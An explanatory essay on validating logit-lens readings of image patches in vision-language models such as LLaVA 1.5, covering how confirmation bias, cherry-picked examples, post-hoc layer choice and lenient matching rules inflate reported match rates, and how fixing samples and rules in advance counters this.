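# Validating logit-lens readings of image patches: hand annotation, match rates and confirmation bias

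## What the logit lens says about an image patch

The logit lens is a technique for reading the internal state of a language model as words. A language model turns text into vectors (long lists of numbers), changes those vectors over several dozen layers, and then converts them into a score for every item in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that last conversion early, to a vector from a middle layer, and returns the highest-scoring items. Researchers first used it on text and now also use it on vision-language models, which are language models with an added component that converts images into vectors the model can process alongside text. In these models, the lens can be applied to small squares of a photograph. For a square of knitted wool, it may return "swe", which looks like the start of "sweater".

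Some of these words clearly suit the picture, but many do not. A researcher who knows the picture can easily see matches that aren't there, so the readings need checking. What we can conclude from a real match depends on the steps that lead from the photograph to the word.

### From photograph to visual token

LLaVA 1.5 is an open vision-language model and a frequent subject of this work. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. The model connects an image encoder, CLIP, to a language model, Vicuna, through a small two-layer network called the projector.

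The software first crops the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder then cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. It turns each patch into a vector and passes all 576 vectors through its own 24 layers. In those layers, a mechanism called attention lets every patch draw information from every other patch, so the vector that leaves the encoder describes more than its own patch. The vector for a green patch, for example, may also contain information about the cow next to it.

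At this point there are 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The projector converts each one to the length of the language model's word vectors, which is 5,120 numbers in the larger version of LLaVA 1.5 that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. Each resulting vector is called a visual token and represents one patch. Despite the name, it doesn't correspond to any entry in the vocabulary. LLaVA keeps the patches in order, so visual token 100 still belongs to patch 100, and a researcher can lay the words from the logit lens back over the photograph.

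The visual tokens then enter the language model, normally ahead of the user's question. In the smaller version of LLaVA 1.5 the language model has 32 layers, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) notes, and each of them changes a vector by adding to it. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

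where *h* is the vector at position *i* after layer *l*, *a* is what attention brings in from other positions, and *f* is the output of a small network that works on that position alone. Attention in the language model only runs backwards, from later positions to earlier ones. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, draw the useful consequence: a visual token that comes before the question cannot contain anything from the question. Whatever the lens returns for a patch, the user's wording did not put it there.

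### From visual token to decoded token

To produce text, a language model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix, the unembedding matrix. The matrix has one row for each vocabulary item, and each row is as long as the vector. Multiplying a row by the vector and adding up the products gives that item's score, or logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with a vector *h* from any layer:

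$$z = W_U\,h_i^{l}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here *z* is the list of logits and *p* the probability of item *j*. (Many models also rescale the vector just before the multiplication. Published formulas for the lens often leave this step out, so anyone repeating a study should look at the code.)

Suppose a patch shows a slat of a park bench, and the vocabulary has only three words. "Bench" gets a logit of 5, "wood" gets 4 and "sky" gets 2. The exponentials of these logits are 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4, which add up to 210.4. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. A word whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

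Now suppose the logits were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The order is the same, but the probabilities are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, which are nearly equal. Most labelled pictures do not show this difference, because they print only the top-k, the *k* highest-scoring decoded tokens for a visual token. Softmax never changes the order, so the top-k list is identical in both cases. The list also always has *k* entries, even when the lens is applied to a vector of random numbers.

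The decoded tokens are often uninformative. The vocabulary consists of common words and pieces of words, so a token may be only part of a word. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that patches in the late layers it examined often decoded to a comma, "a" or "in".

### How the lens reached images

The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post examined GPT-2, a text-only model that predicts the next word, in a version with 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 items. Nostalgebraist multiplied the middle-layer vectors by the output matrix and found that the resulting guesses made sense. Early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right general kind, and the top guess frequently settled on the model's final answer well before the last layer.

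Nothing guarantees this. Nostalgebraist points out that a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. The lens would then return gibberish, even though all the information survived. Nostalgebraist's explanation is that in real models each layer adds a change to the old vector instead of replacing it, and training favours many small changes over a few large ones, which keeps the middle layers in roughly the same coordinates as the final layer. This is plausible, but nostalgebraist acknowledges that it does not account for how abruptly the input word disappears after the first layer, and also warns that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

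The next models studied were image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes instead of a vocabulary of words. Their answer is computed from one vector, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied the output matrix to the patch vectors instead, and knew of no earlier work that had done so. In the last layers, the image's correct class scored highest for many patches. This happened in earlier layers and more often for patches showing the object than for background patches.

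In the last layer of one of Vilas and colleagues' classifiers, the logit lens ranked the correct class first for 72% of the patches on the object, but also for 56% of the patches that did not show it. When they blocked attention between patches, the overall figure fell from 61% to about 0.1%. Most of what the lens reads in a patch vector therefore comes from other patches, so "zebra" on a patch of grass may reflect a zebra elsewhere in the image.

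In 2024 Sonia Joseph, working with Neel Nanda, made the idea popular among interpretability researchers. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, she treated every patch as if it were the class token and printed the highest-scoring class as an emoji. On a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labelled the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, although nobody had trained it to mark out regions. In the same post, it labelled the centre of a green apple as a bagel.

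Researchers extended the logit lens to vision-language models within months. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, used the unembedding matrix to compare image and text vectors inside language models. Later that year, Neo and colleagues read individual patches of LLaVA 1.5 as words. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, independently did much the same and used the resulting probabilities to locate objects in the image.

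### Why it was not supposed to work

For text, middle layers should be readable because training pushes the vector at every position towards predicting the next word. A vector halfway through the layers is therefore a partial prediction in the model's own vocabulary.

Training does not push visual tokens in this way. Liu, Li and colleagues trained the original LLaVA by computing the error only on the words of the assistant's answer (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). No patch has a correct next word, and nothing in the training rewards a visual token for resembling one. When visual tokens enter the language model, they decode to nothing meaningful. In the later layers, however, Neo and colleagues found tokens that described the patch, which they called surprising.

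They suggest that language models build predictions by promoting concepts in vocabulary space, and that they do this even to vectors that did not come from words. Some later evidence is consistent with this. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the projector and left the text-trained language model unchanged. In six of their nine combinations of encoder and language model, the logit lens still returned many more fitting tokens in late layers than in early ones. The effect therefore does not require fine-tuning the language model on images.

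Layers that learned from text also learned to predict what comes next, so the logit lens may return a likely continuation instead of what the patch shows. Krojer and colleagues rendered words as images, and on a patch where their own method returned "couch", the logit lens returned "potato". The model had apparently processed the picture of a word as text and predicted a likely next word. Shukor and Cord found that, in the models they examined, image vectors remain easy to tell apart from text vectors and change less from layer to layer. The decoded token is the vocabulary item that scores highest against a vector rather different from a text vector, so it is at best a loose translation of the patch.

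### Fit, content and use

A photograph with words printed over its patches can suggest three claims: that each word describes what its patch shows, that the patch's vector carries information about that thing, and that the model relies on that information when it writes its answer. These claims are easy to conflate. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes the probabilities for a visual token as "the visual content of patch i as perceived by the model", but the multiplication that produces those probabilities does not establish what the model perceives.

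The logit lens can produce a word that fits the image even when the patch's own visual token has little to do with it. In a photograph of apples, Neo and colleagues found number words at background patches, possibly a count of the apples. When they ablated the visual tokens at those patches, replacing them with an average vector, the numbers still appeared in the lens and the model's description of the image did not change. They suspect the numbers are an artefact of the language model's processing. Someone scoring the image by eye could still have marked those patches as correct.

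Content can also be present in a patch when no fitting word appears among the top words. For a red traffic light, Veikherman and colleagues tested whether "red" ranked above the other colours at the patches inside the object's outline, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting scores from all layers. A colour word can rank above every other colour and still be thousands of places down the full vocabulary, where a top-five list would miss it.

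The same study gives the best reason to distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses. In its opening example, a model answers "green" when the light is red, either because it never encoded the red or because it encoded the red but failed to use it. Across more than 6,000 images, Veikherman and colleagues estimate that failure to use encoded evidence accounts for 84% of LLaVA 1.6's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL's, with conservative lower bounds of 78% and 61%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they depend on an imperfect classifier and on an assumption about how it behaves when the evidence becomes easier or harder to see. But even the lower bounds would mean that these models commonly fail to use information they have encoded.

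*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that only read a model's state, which show what the model represents, from interventions, which show what it uses by changing something and observing the output. Jiang and colleagues intervened by subtracting an object's direction, taken from the model's vector for the object's name, from all the image vectors. Applied to one object at a time, this removed 86% of the hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions, but only 7% of the objects that LLaVA had correctly detected. So the captions did depend on the edited vectors, at least for objects that were not in the image. Because the edit rarely removed real objects, reading "cat" on a patch that shows a cat is not evidence that subtracting the "cat" direction would remove the cat from the caption.

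Fit is the most modest of these claims. For image classifiers, it is also nearly the easiest to check automatically, because the classes form a closed list and every image has a label. Vilas and colleagues could count how often the right class came first. Automation is harder with a language model, because its vocabulary is open and a patch has no single right name. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". All of these are true of the patch, but a program that compares decoded tokens with the label "bird" would reject most of them.

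Matches are harder to judge when the token is only a fragment of a word. Neo and colleagues found "diam" on a patterned sweater and completed it to "diamond", which they call an educated guess. The pattern makes that reasonable, but "diam" also begins "diameter", and you can't tell from the token alone which word is right. On another photograph, the tokens for "year" and "month" appeared in Chinese and Korean. Someone has to decide, usually while looking at the picture, whether to count a fragment, a foreign word, or a word as loosely related as "animal" is to a goldfinch's wing. Measurements inside the model can't settle these questions, because the answers depend on how people understand the word and the picture.

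## How expectation and selection mislead interpreters

The person who decides that "diam" stands for "diamond" has usually seen the patterned sweater first. Knowing the picture can influence that decision through confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. Wanting the method to work can also lead to cherry-picking, which means showing other people favourable patches without saying how they were selected. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of research that explains neural networks through their internal parts, warn that both can make a model look more interpretable than it is, but they don't measure either effect. Other researchers have found convincing interpretations that failed a check, and medical researchers have measured how expectations affect assessors.

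### Judging an example and choosing it

A researcher might open a photograph of a kitchen in a viewer that shows the top five decoded tokens for the patch under the cursor. She knows it is a kitchen before she reads any tokens. She moves the cursor to the kettle rather than the blank wall because a word there would be interesting. The kettle patch returns "st", a comma, "the", "pot" and "ing". She reads "st" as the start of "steam" or "stove", counts "pot" as close enough to "kettle", and ignores the rest. When a patch of wall later returns "cup", she remembers the cup on the table and decides that the patch has picked up context.

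Each of these readings is defensible. But in a photograph of a road she would have read "st" as "street", and she would have accepted "cup" on a wall patch even if the cup had been on the floor. She would have counted very few lists of five tokens as failures. Confirmation bias affected where she looked, how she completed the fragment, and how she excused a word that did not fit its patch. Cherry-picking happens later, when she chooses the kettle example for a figure in her paper.

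A hypothetical study shows how expectation could change a match rate. Researchers sample 1,000 patches, ten from each of 100 images, and read five decoded tokens per patch. Of these patches, 150 have a token that anyone would accept as a match, 600 have none that anyone would accept, and 250 have only a doubtful one, such as a fragment or a loosely related word. An annotator who accepts four-fifths of the doubtful cases reports 350 matches, a rate of 35%, while one who accepts one-fifth reports 200, or 20%. Expectation alone could account for this difference without either annotator making an absurd judgement.

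Cherry-picking can mislead readers even when every judgement is correct. Researchers could judge 1,000 patches accurately, find 150 matches, and print only six of them. A reader who sees only those six can't tell that the match rate was 15%. Blinding the annotators wouldn't prevent this, because the bias comes from choosing which patches to print. Those patches need to be drawn at random, and blinding is still needed to help keep annotators from judging matches too generously.

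### Convincing interpretations that failed a check

Interpreters have long used a procedure much like browsing patches. To find out what a neuron in a language model responds to, they collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for a common theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this with BERT, an early language model. They ran a large dataset of sentences through it and read the ones that most strongly activated a chosen neuron in the final layer. These sentences seemed to share a clear pattern. But when the sentences came from a different dataset, human annotators saw a very different meaning in the same part of the model.

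Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to the data. A text dataset covers only a narrow slice of the sentences that English allows. Some of its sentences must score highest on any given neuron, and because the dataset is narrow, those sentences are likely to resemble one another. The resemblance the annotators saw was real, but they mistook a fact about one dataset for a fact about the neuron, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. Patch readings carry the same risk. If every photograph shows a park, "wood" and "green" will fit many patches, whatever the model has encoded about each one.

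A stricter check is to test whether the interpretation would appear even if the model had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which it would. In one of the earliest, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. A map that explains what the classifier learned should then change drastically. Some methods passed this test, but others produced maps that still looked plausible. Those methods behaved rather like edge detectors, tracing the outlines in the photograph, so a person who saw the outline of a bird could easily conclude that the classifier had been attending to the bird.

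Heap and colleagues (2025) did something similar with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that re-express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction has one clear meaning. The researchers trained them on transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with random weights and still found directions that looked interpretable. This can happen because even a random network gives similar vectors to similar inputs, so a direction can respond consistently to one word without the network having learned anything about it.

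A reader can mistake a saliency map from a model with random weights for a meaningful one without adding any meaning of their own, but with the logit lens the reader has to supply most of the meaning. If all of a vision-language model's weights were random, including the output matrix, similar patches might still return similar tokens, but the tokens would be arbitrary. Every patch of sky might return "Tuesday", for example. If an annotator still found many matches, those matches would come from coincidence and generous judging. Annotators do supply meaning, as the completed fragments show, so a match rate is hard to interpret without a chance rate beside it.

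The dead salmon in the title comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for the large number of spots tested, found spots in the salmon's brain where activity was significantly related to the task. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one in twenty tests comes out positive when there is nothing to find, so a scan with thousands of spots will almost always contain some "active" ones.

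*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in a language model. It feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights and averages the internal vectors over each sentence. At each layer, it tests whether the main directions of variation in those vectors correlate with the review's sentiment (positive or negative). Several do, at p < 0.05. A simple classifier trained on the same vectors also predicts the sentiment with some success, even though the network has learned nothing about films. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests, and calls this the easy case because applying the correction removes the effect. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than what a randomised network produces.

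A researcher who browses patches runs many comparisons too, but without p-values to correct. In the smaller version of LLaVA 1.5, one photograph yields 576 visual tokens in each of 32 layers, or 18,432 vectors. With five decoded tokens for each, that makes 92,160 tokens. If only one in a thousand fitted its patch by accident, a single photograph would still contain about 92 accidental fits, more than enough for a striking figure. (The one in a thousand is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. With common words such as "white" the real rate could be much higher.)

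A check can also reject a good interpretation. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that some methods that swap part of a model's internal state to find where it stores a concept can create illusions of understanding. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion includes even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Wu and colleagues have a stake in the dispute, since Geiger is the lead author of one of the criticized methods, but the general point still holds. A program that rejects "wing" on the goldfinch has not shown that the reading is bad.

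These studies show that an interpretation can look convincing and be wrong, but not that anyone's beliefs caused the error. In the salmon study, nobody expected the fish to judge people's emotions, and the false result came from the scanner software. Isolating the effect of expectation requires comparing people who judge the same thing but have different knowledge.

### What knowing does to an assessor

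In some clinical trials, two sets of assessors judge the same outcome, such as whether a wound has healed, but only one set knows which patients received the treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average, though the margin of uncertainty was wide and the effect varied between trials. Because both sets judged the same outcome in the same trial, the difference is hard to attribute to anything except what they knew.

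In biology the evidence is broader and less direct. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, used text mining and a literature review to compare studies that recorded data blind with studies that did not. Blind recording was uncommon, and non-blind studies tended to report larger effects and more significant p-values. Some of that gap could have another cause, because laboratories that work blind may also be more careful in other ways.

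Holman and colleagues note that such bias is strongest when researchers expect a particular result, measure something subjective, and have an incentive to confirm their prediction. All three conditions apply to someone scoring the output of their own lens. The 36% figure doesn't carry over, though, because a doctor judging a wound and a researcher judging "diam" face different kinds of ambiguity. A doctor can also assess a wound without knowing the treatment, but an annotator has to see the patch to decide whether a word fits it. Blinding in a patch study therefore has to hide something else, such as the method or layer that produced the tokens, or whether they came from this image.

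### Whether anyone can tell

Readers could protect themselves from cherry-picking if it left visible traces. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does in a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. In the paper's fictional example, a bank's model rejects Alice's loan application, and Bob tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have succeeded if she were a man. Bob withholds this second explanation, even though it changes only one thing and he had said that he preferred explanations that change as few things as possible.

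Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if it does not rank first, by the stated criterion, among all the explanations the stated procedure could produce. They then tested how well an auditor could catch a provider who claims only to prefer explanations with few changes but secretly avoids those that mention sex, relationship or marital status. Even with the provider's full stated procedure, the auditor found no discrepancy in the first ten cases. Over 100 cases, eight of the chosen explanations were worse than an available alternative.

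Detection was harder when the auditor didn't know the random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that determine the random steps in a search. Hinns and colleagues varied the model's seed 50 times and the explanation search's seed 50 times, and ran each variant with and without the secret restriction, which gave 100 pairs of runs, each run averaged over 500 cases. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the manipulated explanations looked better than the honest ones by the stated criterion. This can happen because the search stops at the first explanation that works, and what it finds first depends largely on chance. In most pairs the restricted run changed more features, so an auditor who could repeat the whole experiment might notice the restriction, but one with a single set of explanations could not distinguish its effect from ordinary variation.

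These experiments used a table of personal data, mostly with a single search method, so their percentages aren't evidence about image patches. The source of variation also differs. The logit lens involves no random search and returns the same tokens every time for a given model, image and layer, so a researcher who wants a better figure has to change the image, patch, layer or model. Most lens figures also come without a stated ranking, so Hinns and colleagues' definition cannot strictly apply to them. The looser definition can still apply when a figure shows favourable examples and the caption doesn't say where they came from.

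Two of their observations do apply to logit-lens readings. First, reproducing a result does not rule out selection. Anyone who runs the published code on the patches in a figure will get the same tokens, which confirms that the tokens are real but not that they are typical. The code also contains no record of the patches that the researcher looked at and passed over. Second, a provider can inspect the explanations and then announce a reasonable-sounding criterion by which the preferred one is best. A lens researcher does the same by deciding, after reading the tokens, that foreign words count as matches but punctuation does not.

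Unlike Hinns and colleagues' auditor, readers of lens figures can sample their own patches if the model is public. Suppose a figure shows six clear matches, each from a different image. At a true match rate of 15%, six randomly chosen patches would all match about once in 88,000 draws (0.15 to the sixth power). At 60%, they would all match about once in 21 draws. The figure could therefore reflect a very good lens or selective choice of examples, and checking a few dozen new random patches would usually show which. Krojer and colleagues printed 20 randomly sampled examples for their own method and two others. The logit-lens entries include "GOLD", on a patch that another method also read as gold, but also "classpath" and "UnitOfWork", programming terms that an author choosing examples by hand would be unlikely to pick.

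### Expecting to find nothing

Expectation can also make interpreters miss meaning that is there. An appendix to *LatentLens* describes how, when the project began in December 2024, the team assumed without testing that visual tokens could not be read by looking up their nearest neighbours in the embedding matrix. (This matrix holds the vectors that a language model uses for its input words, whereas the logit lens uses the output matrix.) Several papers had hinted that such neighbours were meaningless. The first author had also read that image vectors and text vectors occupy separate narrow regions of the space, and prematurely concluded that there was nothing to look up.

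Instead, they designed experiments to explain it. They thought real photographs might be too messy for one visual token to match one word, so they built an artificial dataset of coloured squares and trained a model to name the colours in order. They expected to see colour words among the neighbours but found few, and fewer interpretable neighbours overall than they later found for natural photographs. They also studied visual tokens with unusually large values and swapped internal states between runs. They didn't open an interactive demo and look at the neighbours for ordinary photographs until around July, when they found many meaningful words. In the model they were viewing, between 40% and 60% of the visual tokens were interpretable.

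They were also lucky that the demo showed OLMo, a language model, combined with the CLIP image encoder. In the published evaluation, which used an AI model to judge the words, this method made 34% to 62% of visual tokens interpretable in the OLMo models, but less than 20% in those built on Qwen2. If the demo had shown a Qwen2 model, the same afternoon of browsing might have given them examples that supported what they already believed.

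This is one team's recollection, and it suits a paper whose main claim is that earlier methods underestimated visual tokens. Still, the account is detailed and not especially flattering to the team. It also shows an easily overlooked form of confirmation bias, because Krojer and colleagues' belief affected what they thought worth checking during those months, even though they did not misjudge any tokens. A sceptical annotator can also misjudge tokens by rejecting every doubtful fragment, like the one in the invented study who reports 20%. Someone comparing a new lens with an old one may hold both expectations at once, and accept doubtful words from one lens while rejecting similar words from the other.

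### What browsing can justify

The appendix in *LatentLens* also contains the best defence of browsing decoded tokens, which overturned an assumption that months of more elaborate experiments had not. Much of the work on lenses also began when someone printed tokens and noticed that they made sense. Researchers need to see what decoded tokens look like before they can write a sensible matching rule, and they would not think to investigate number words on background patches without having come across a few. A researcher forming a hypothesis can use any example that suggests one, even an unrepresentative one.

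That defence covers the decision about what to test, but not claims about frequency. A few examples are enough to show that some patches return fitting words. Saying that "patches return fitting words" is a claim about most patches, and a gallery of good cases doesn't support it, even if the researcher found them honestly. The defence also doesn't excuse a caption that leaves out how the examples were found. A researcher who writes that she browsed 40 images and chose the clearest patches has not cherry-picked, because the reader knows how much weight to give the examples.

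The examples that suggested a hypothesis cannot also confirm it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that non-independent analyses in neuroscience produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. Typically, researchers picked the brain regions with the strongest correlations and then reported the strength of those correlations in the same data. Researchers using the logit lens would make the same mistake if they looked through all the layers, chose the one with the most fitting words, and reported its match rate on the patches they had used to choose it.

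A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the error. Suppose the true match rate is 20% in every one of 32 layers, and a researcher reads 100 patches per layer. The observed rates will scatter around 20% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

or four percentage points. If the layers varied independently, the best of the 32 would lie about two standard deviations above the average, at roughly 28%. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the real inflation would be smaller. But some of it would remain even if the researcher judged every patch correctly, and it would disappear once she read the same layer on 100 new patches.

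## Fixing the sample and the matching rule before looking

If a researcher decides what to sample and what to count after seeing the decoded tokens, she can reach very different match rates even when she judges every patch correctly. Writing the decisions down first prevents this. While drafting the rule, she should read tokens only from pilot images that she then leaves out of the study.

Researchers can reasonably choose different samples and matching rules. Neo and colleagues took photographs containing a large object, looked only at the patches on that object, read the highest-scoring token, and accepted only the object's own name. Krojer and colleagues took random patches, read five words for each, and accepted any word related to the patch or to the rest of the picture. The same model could have a low match rate under one method and a high rate under the other.

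### Images and patches

Neo and colleagues used 170 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which people have outlined and named everyday objects. They chose objects roughly half as wide and a third as high as the image. Somebody else has already named the object in each patch, so the researcher can't adjust the right answer to suit the token. But the resulting match rate applies only to patches on large, named objects, and many patches in an ordinary photograph show wall, sky, grass or the edge of something.

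A random sample of patches shows how often the lens returns a fitting word overall. Suppose a fifth of all patches lie on large objects, and 40% of those have a match, compared with 10% of the rest. A study of object patches would report 40%, and a study of random patches would report 16% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%). Both figures are correct, but only the second describes the whole photograph. Most random patches have no label, however, so a person or an AI model has to judge each one.

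Filtering the images can also change the match rate. For a separate experiment that removed visual tokens, Neo and colleagues kept only photographs in which the model named the object correctly and stopped naming it once they had covered it with noise. That makes sense for finding out which vectors a correct answer depends on, but it would be a mistake in a study of match rates. It would discard the photographs in which the model misidentifies the object, and decoded tokens may fit less often in those.

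The researcher should draw patches from the image as the model receives it, not from the original file. LLaVA 1.5's software crops the photograph, so part of the original may have no visual token. In the models that Krojer and colleagues trained, two of the encoders receive the photograph squashed into a square. The third, CLIP, receives the whole photograph with padding around it, so a random draw will sometimes land on padding. The researcher can exclude padding by its position before she decodes anything, but she shouldn't drop a patch later because it looks empty, since a blank wall is part of the photograph and the lens may return "white" for it.

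She also has to decide how many patches to take from each image. Krojer and colleagues sampled 100 patches from 100 images. Taking ten from each image is faster, since an annotator who has understood a photograph can judge several of its patches quickly. But patches from one photograph resemble one another, so 1,000 patches from 100 photographs contain less information than 1,000 from 1,000.

### The layer

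Neo and colleagues chose the layer after seeing the results. For each photograph, they took the layer where the most object patches decoded to the right name, then averaged the match rates from these layers to get 23.7%.

To see what this procedure does, imagine 40 patches per photograph, a true match rate of 10% in every layer, and ten layers that vary independently. Each layer has four matches on average, but by luck some will have two and others six. Let *F*(*m*) be the probability that one layer has at most *m* matches. The probability that all ten layers have at most *m* is then *F*(*m*) to the tenth power, and the average number of matches in the best layer is

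$$\sum_{m=0}^{39}\left(1-F(m)^{10}\right)\approx 7.1$$

out of 40, which is between 17% and 18%. No layer in this example has a true rate above 10%.

Averaging over 170 photographs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the inflation, because chance affects the choice of layer again for each photograph. If the researcher chose one layer for the whole set, she would compare the ten layers on 6,800 patches each, and the best layer's match rate would average less than 11%.

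Real layers are correlated, so the inflation is smaller than in the example, by an amount that depends on the model. Luck also can't explain why Neo and colleagues found their best layers at layer 25.7 of 33 on average, since that average would have been about 17 if all the layers had been equally good. The later layers did return more correct names, but 23.7% probably still overstates what any one of them would achieve on new photographs.

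A researcher can avoid this by fixing one layer in advance, using published work or pilot images, or by reporting every layer she reads. Fixing a layer saves a great deal of annotation, but the chosen layer may suit one model and not another. Veikherman and colleagues found no universal layer at which visual evidence becomes accessible. The layer depended heavily on the model and on whether they looked for a colour, a material or a shape.

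Which layers to average over is also a choice, though a less obvious one. Krojer and colleagues read nine layers, five of them from the first quarter of the model, where the logit lens works badly. For the combination of OLMo and CLIP, the average rate over all nine layers was 34.3%, but the rate at layers 24 and 30 was between 60% and 80%. If they had read only late layers, they would have reported about twice the rate for the same model and patches.

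### How many decoded tokens

Reading only the top token is easy to explain and leaves little room for generous judging, but it can miss a good word ranked second behind a comma. Krojer and colleagues read five tokens and count the patch as a match if any of them fits. This rule is more lenient and produces more matches by chance.

The researcher also has to decide how to handle repeats, because a vocabulary can contain "Gold" and "gold" as separate items. On one of Krojer and colleagues' randomly sampled patches, a lens that searches the embedding matrix returned both, followed by "white". If she merges the repeats and fills the gap with the next item, she is reading past the top five.

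### Deciding what counts as a match

A reader can most easily supply the match when the token is a word fragment, as with the "educated guess" that turned "diam" into "diamond". Neo and colleagues also completed "gaz" to "gaze" on a photograph of a child in a go-kart. Without the picture, "gaz" could be the start of "gazelle" or "gazebo".

Rejecting every fragment would solve this but would also lose some genuine matches. A compromise is to complete each fragment without looking at the picture, for instance with a program that prints the most common English word beginning with those letters. "Diam" would probably become "diamond" and count, while "swe" might become "sweet" and fail on a sweater. The rule would then reject a reading that is probably right, but what the annotator hoped to find would not have affected the decision. Krojer and colleagues' own method takes its words from stored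 sentences, so it can join "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry". The logit lens returns a vocabulary item with no sentence around it, so its fragments can't be completed this way.

Tokens in other languages need to be translated without reference to the picture. An English-only rule is simple, but it may penalise a model whose vocabulary contains a lot of Chinese, which matters when the study compares models. Even after translation, an annotator has to decide whether the word describes any part of the picture. For example, Neo and colleagues found tokens for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean for a photograph of a switch.

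Synonyms cause little trouble, since few people would reject "sofa" for a couch. Broader terms are harder to judge. "Bird" and "animal" both fit a goldfinch, but so does "thing", which fits every other patch too. An experiment by Krojer and colleagues shows how much such words can add to a match rate. They trained one model to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was, instead of training it to describe images. With their own lens, the share of interpretable visual tokens fell by 34 percentage points to about 38%. The words that still counted as matches were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A written list of excluded words would have removed most of these matches.

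Parts and textures should count as matches because they are often more informative than the object's name. Neo and colleagues found "cross" and "diam" on the patterned sweater, and a rule that accepts only "sweater" would reject both. Colours are also true descriptions, but there are few of them and each fits many patches. Five of the six most frequent words that Krojer and colleagues' judge model classed as directly visible were "black", "white", "gray", "brown" and "orange". If colours have their own code, the researcher can calculate the match rate with and without them.

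Some words describe a neighbouring patch. A square of 14 by 14 pixels often shows nothing that a person could recognise, so Krojer and colleagues marked a region that also covered the eight surrounding patches. Some evidence suggests that the model stores information about an object at least one patch beyond its outline. When Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens on an object with an average vector, LLaVA 1.5 no longer mentioned the object in a third of the descriptions that had included it. When they also replaced the ring of patches around the object, this rose to 72%. Replacing 40 random patches, slightly more than the object and its ring together, had almost no effect. But a larger region also contains more things that a word could match by accident, so the region has to be the same size for every lens in a comparison.

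Numbers need a narrow rule, because a photograph with many objects contains two of one thing, three of another, and so on. If the lens returns "five" for a patch of tablecloth, five apples in the bowl shouldn't make it a match. It could count if the marked region shows the numeral or exactly five things. Punctuation and words such as "a" or "in" shouldn't count, because nothing in a patch could show that they are wrong. Patches that return only such tokens must still stay in the sample, because they are failures of the lens and removing them would raise the match rate.

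### Concrete, abstract and global matches

A word for the whole scene, such as "kitchen" on a patch of kettle, is not clearly right or wrong. Krojer and colleagues sort matches into three categories to handle such cases. A concrete match names something visible in the marked region, such as an object or one of its parts, a colour, a material, a shape or printed text. An abstract match names something related to the region but not literally there, such as an activity, a mood or a function. A global match names something visible elsewhere in the image but not in the region. For the kettle patch, "steel" would be concrete, "cooking" would be abstract, and "cup" would be global if a cup appeared elsewhere in the image.

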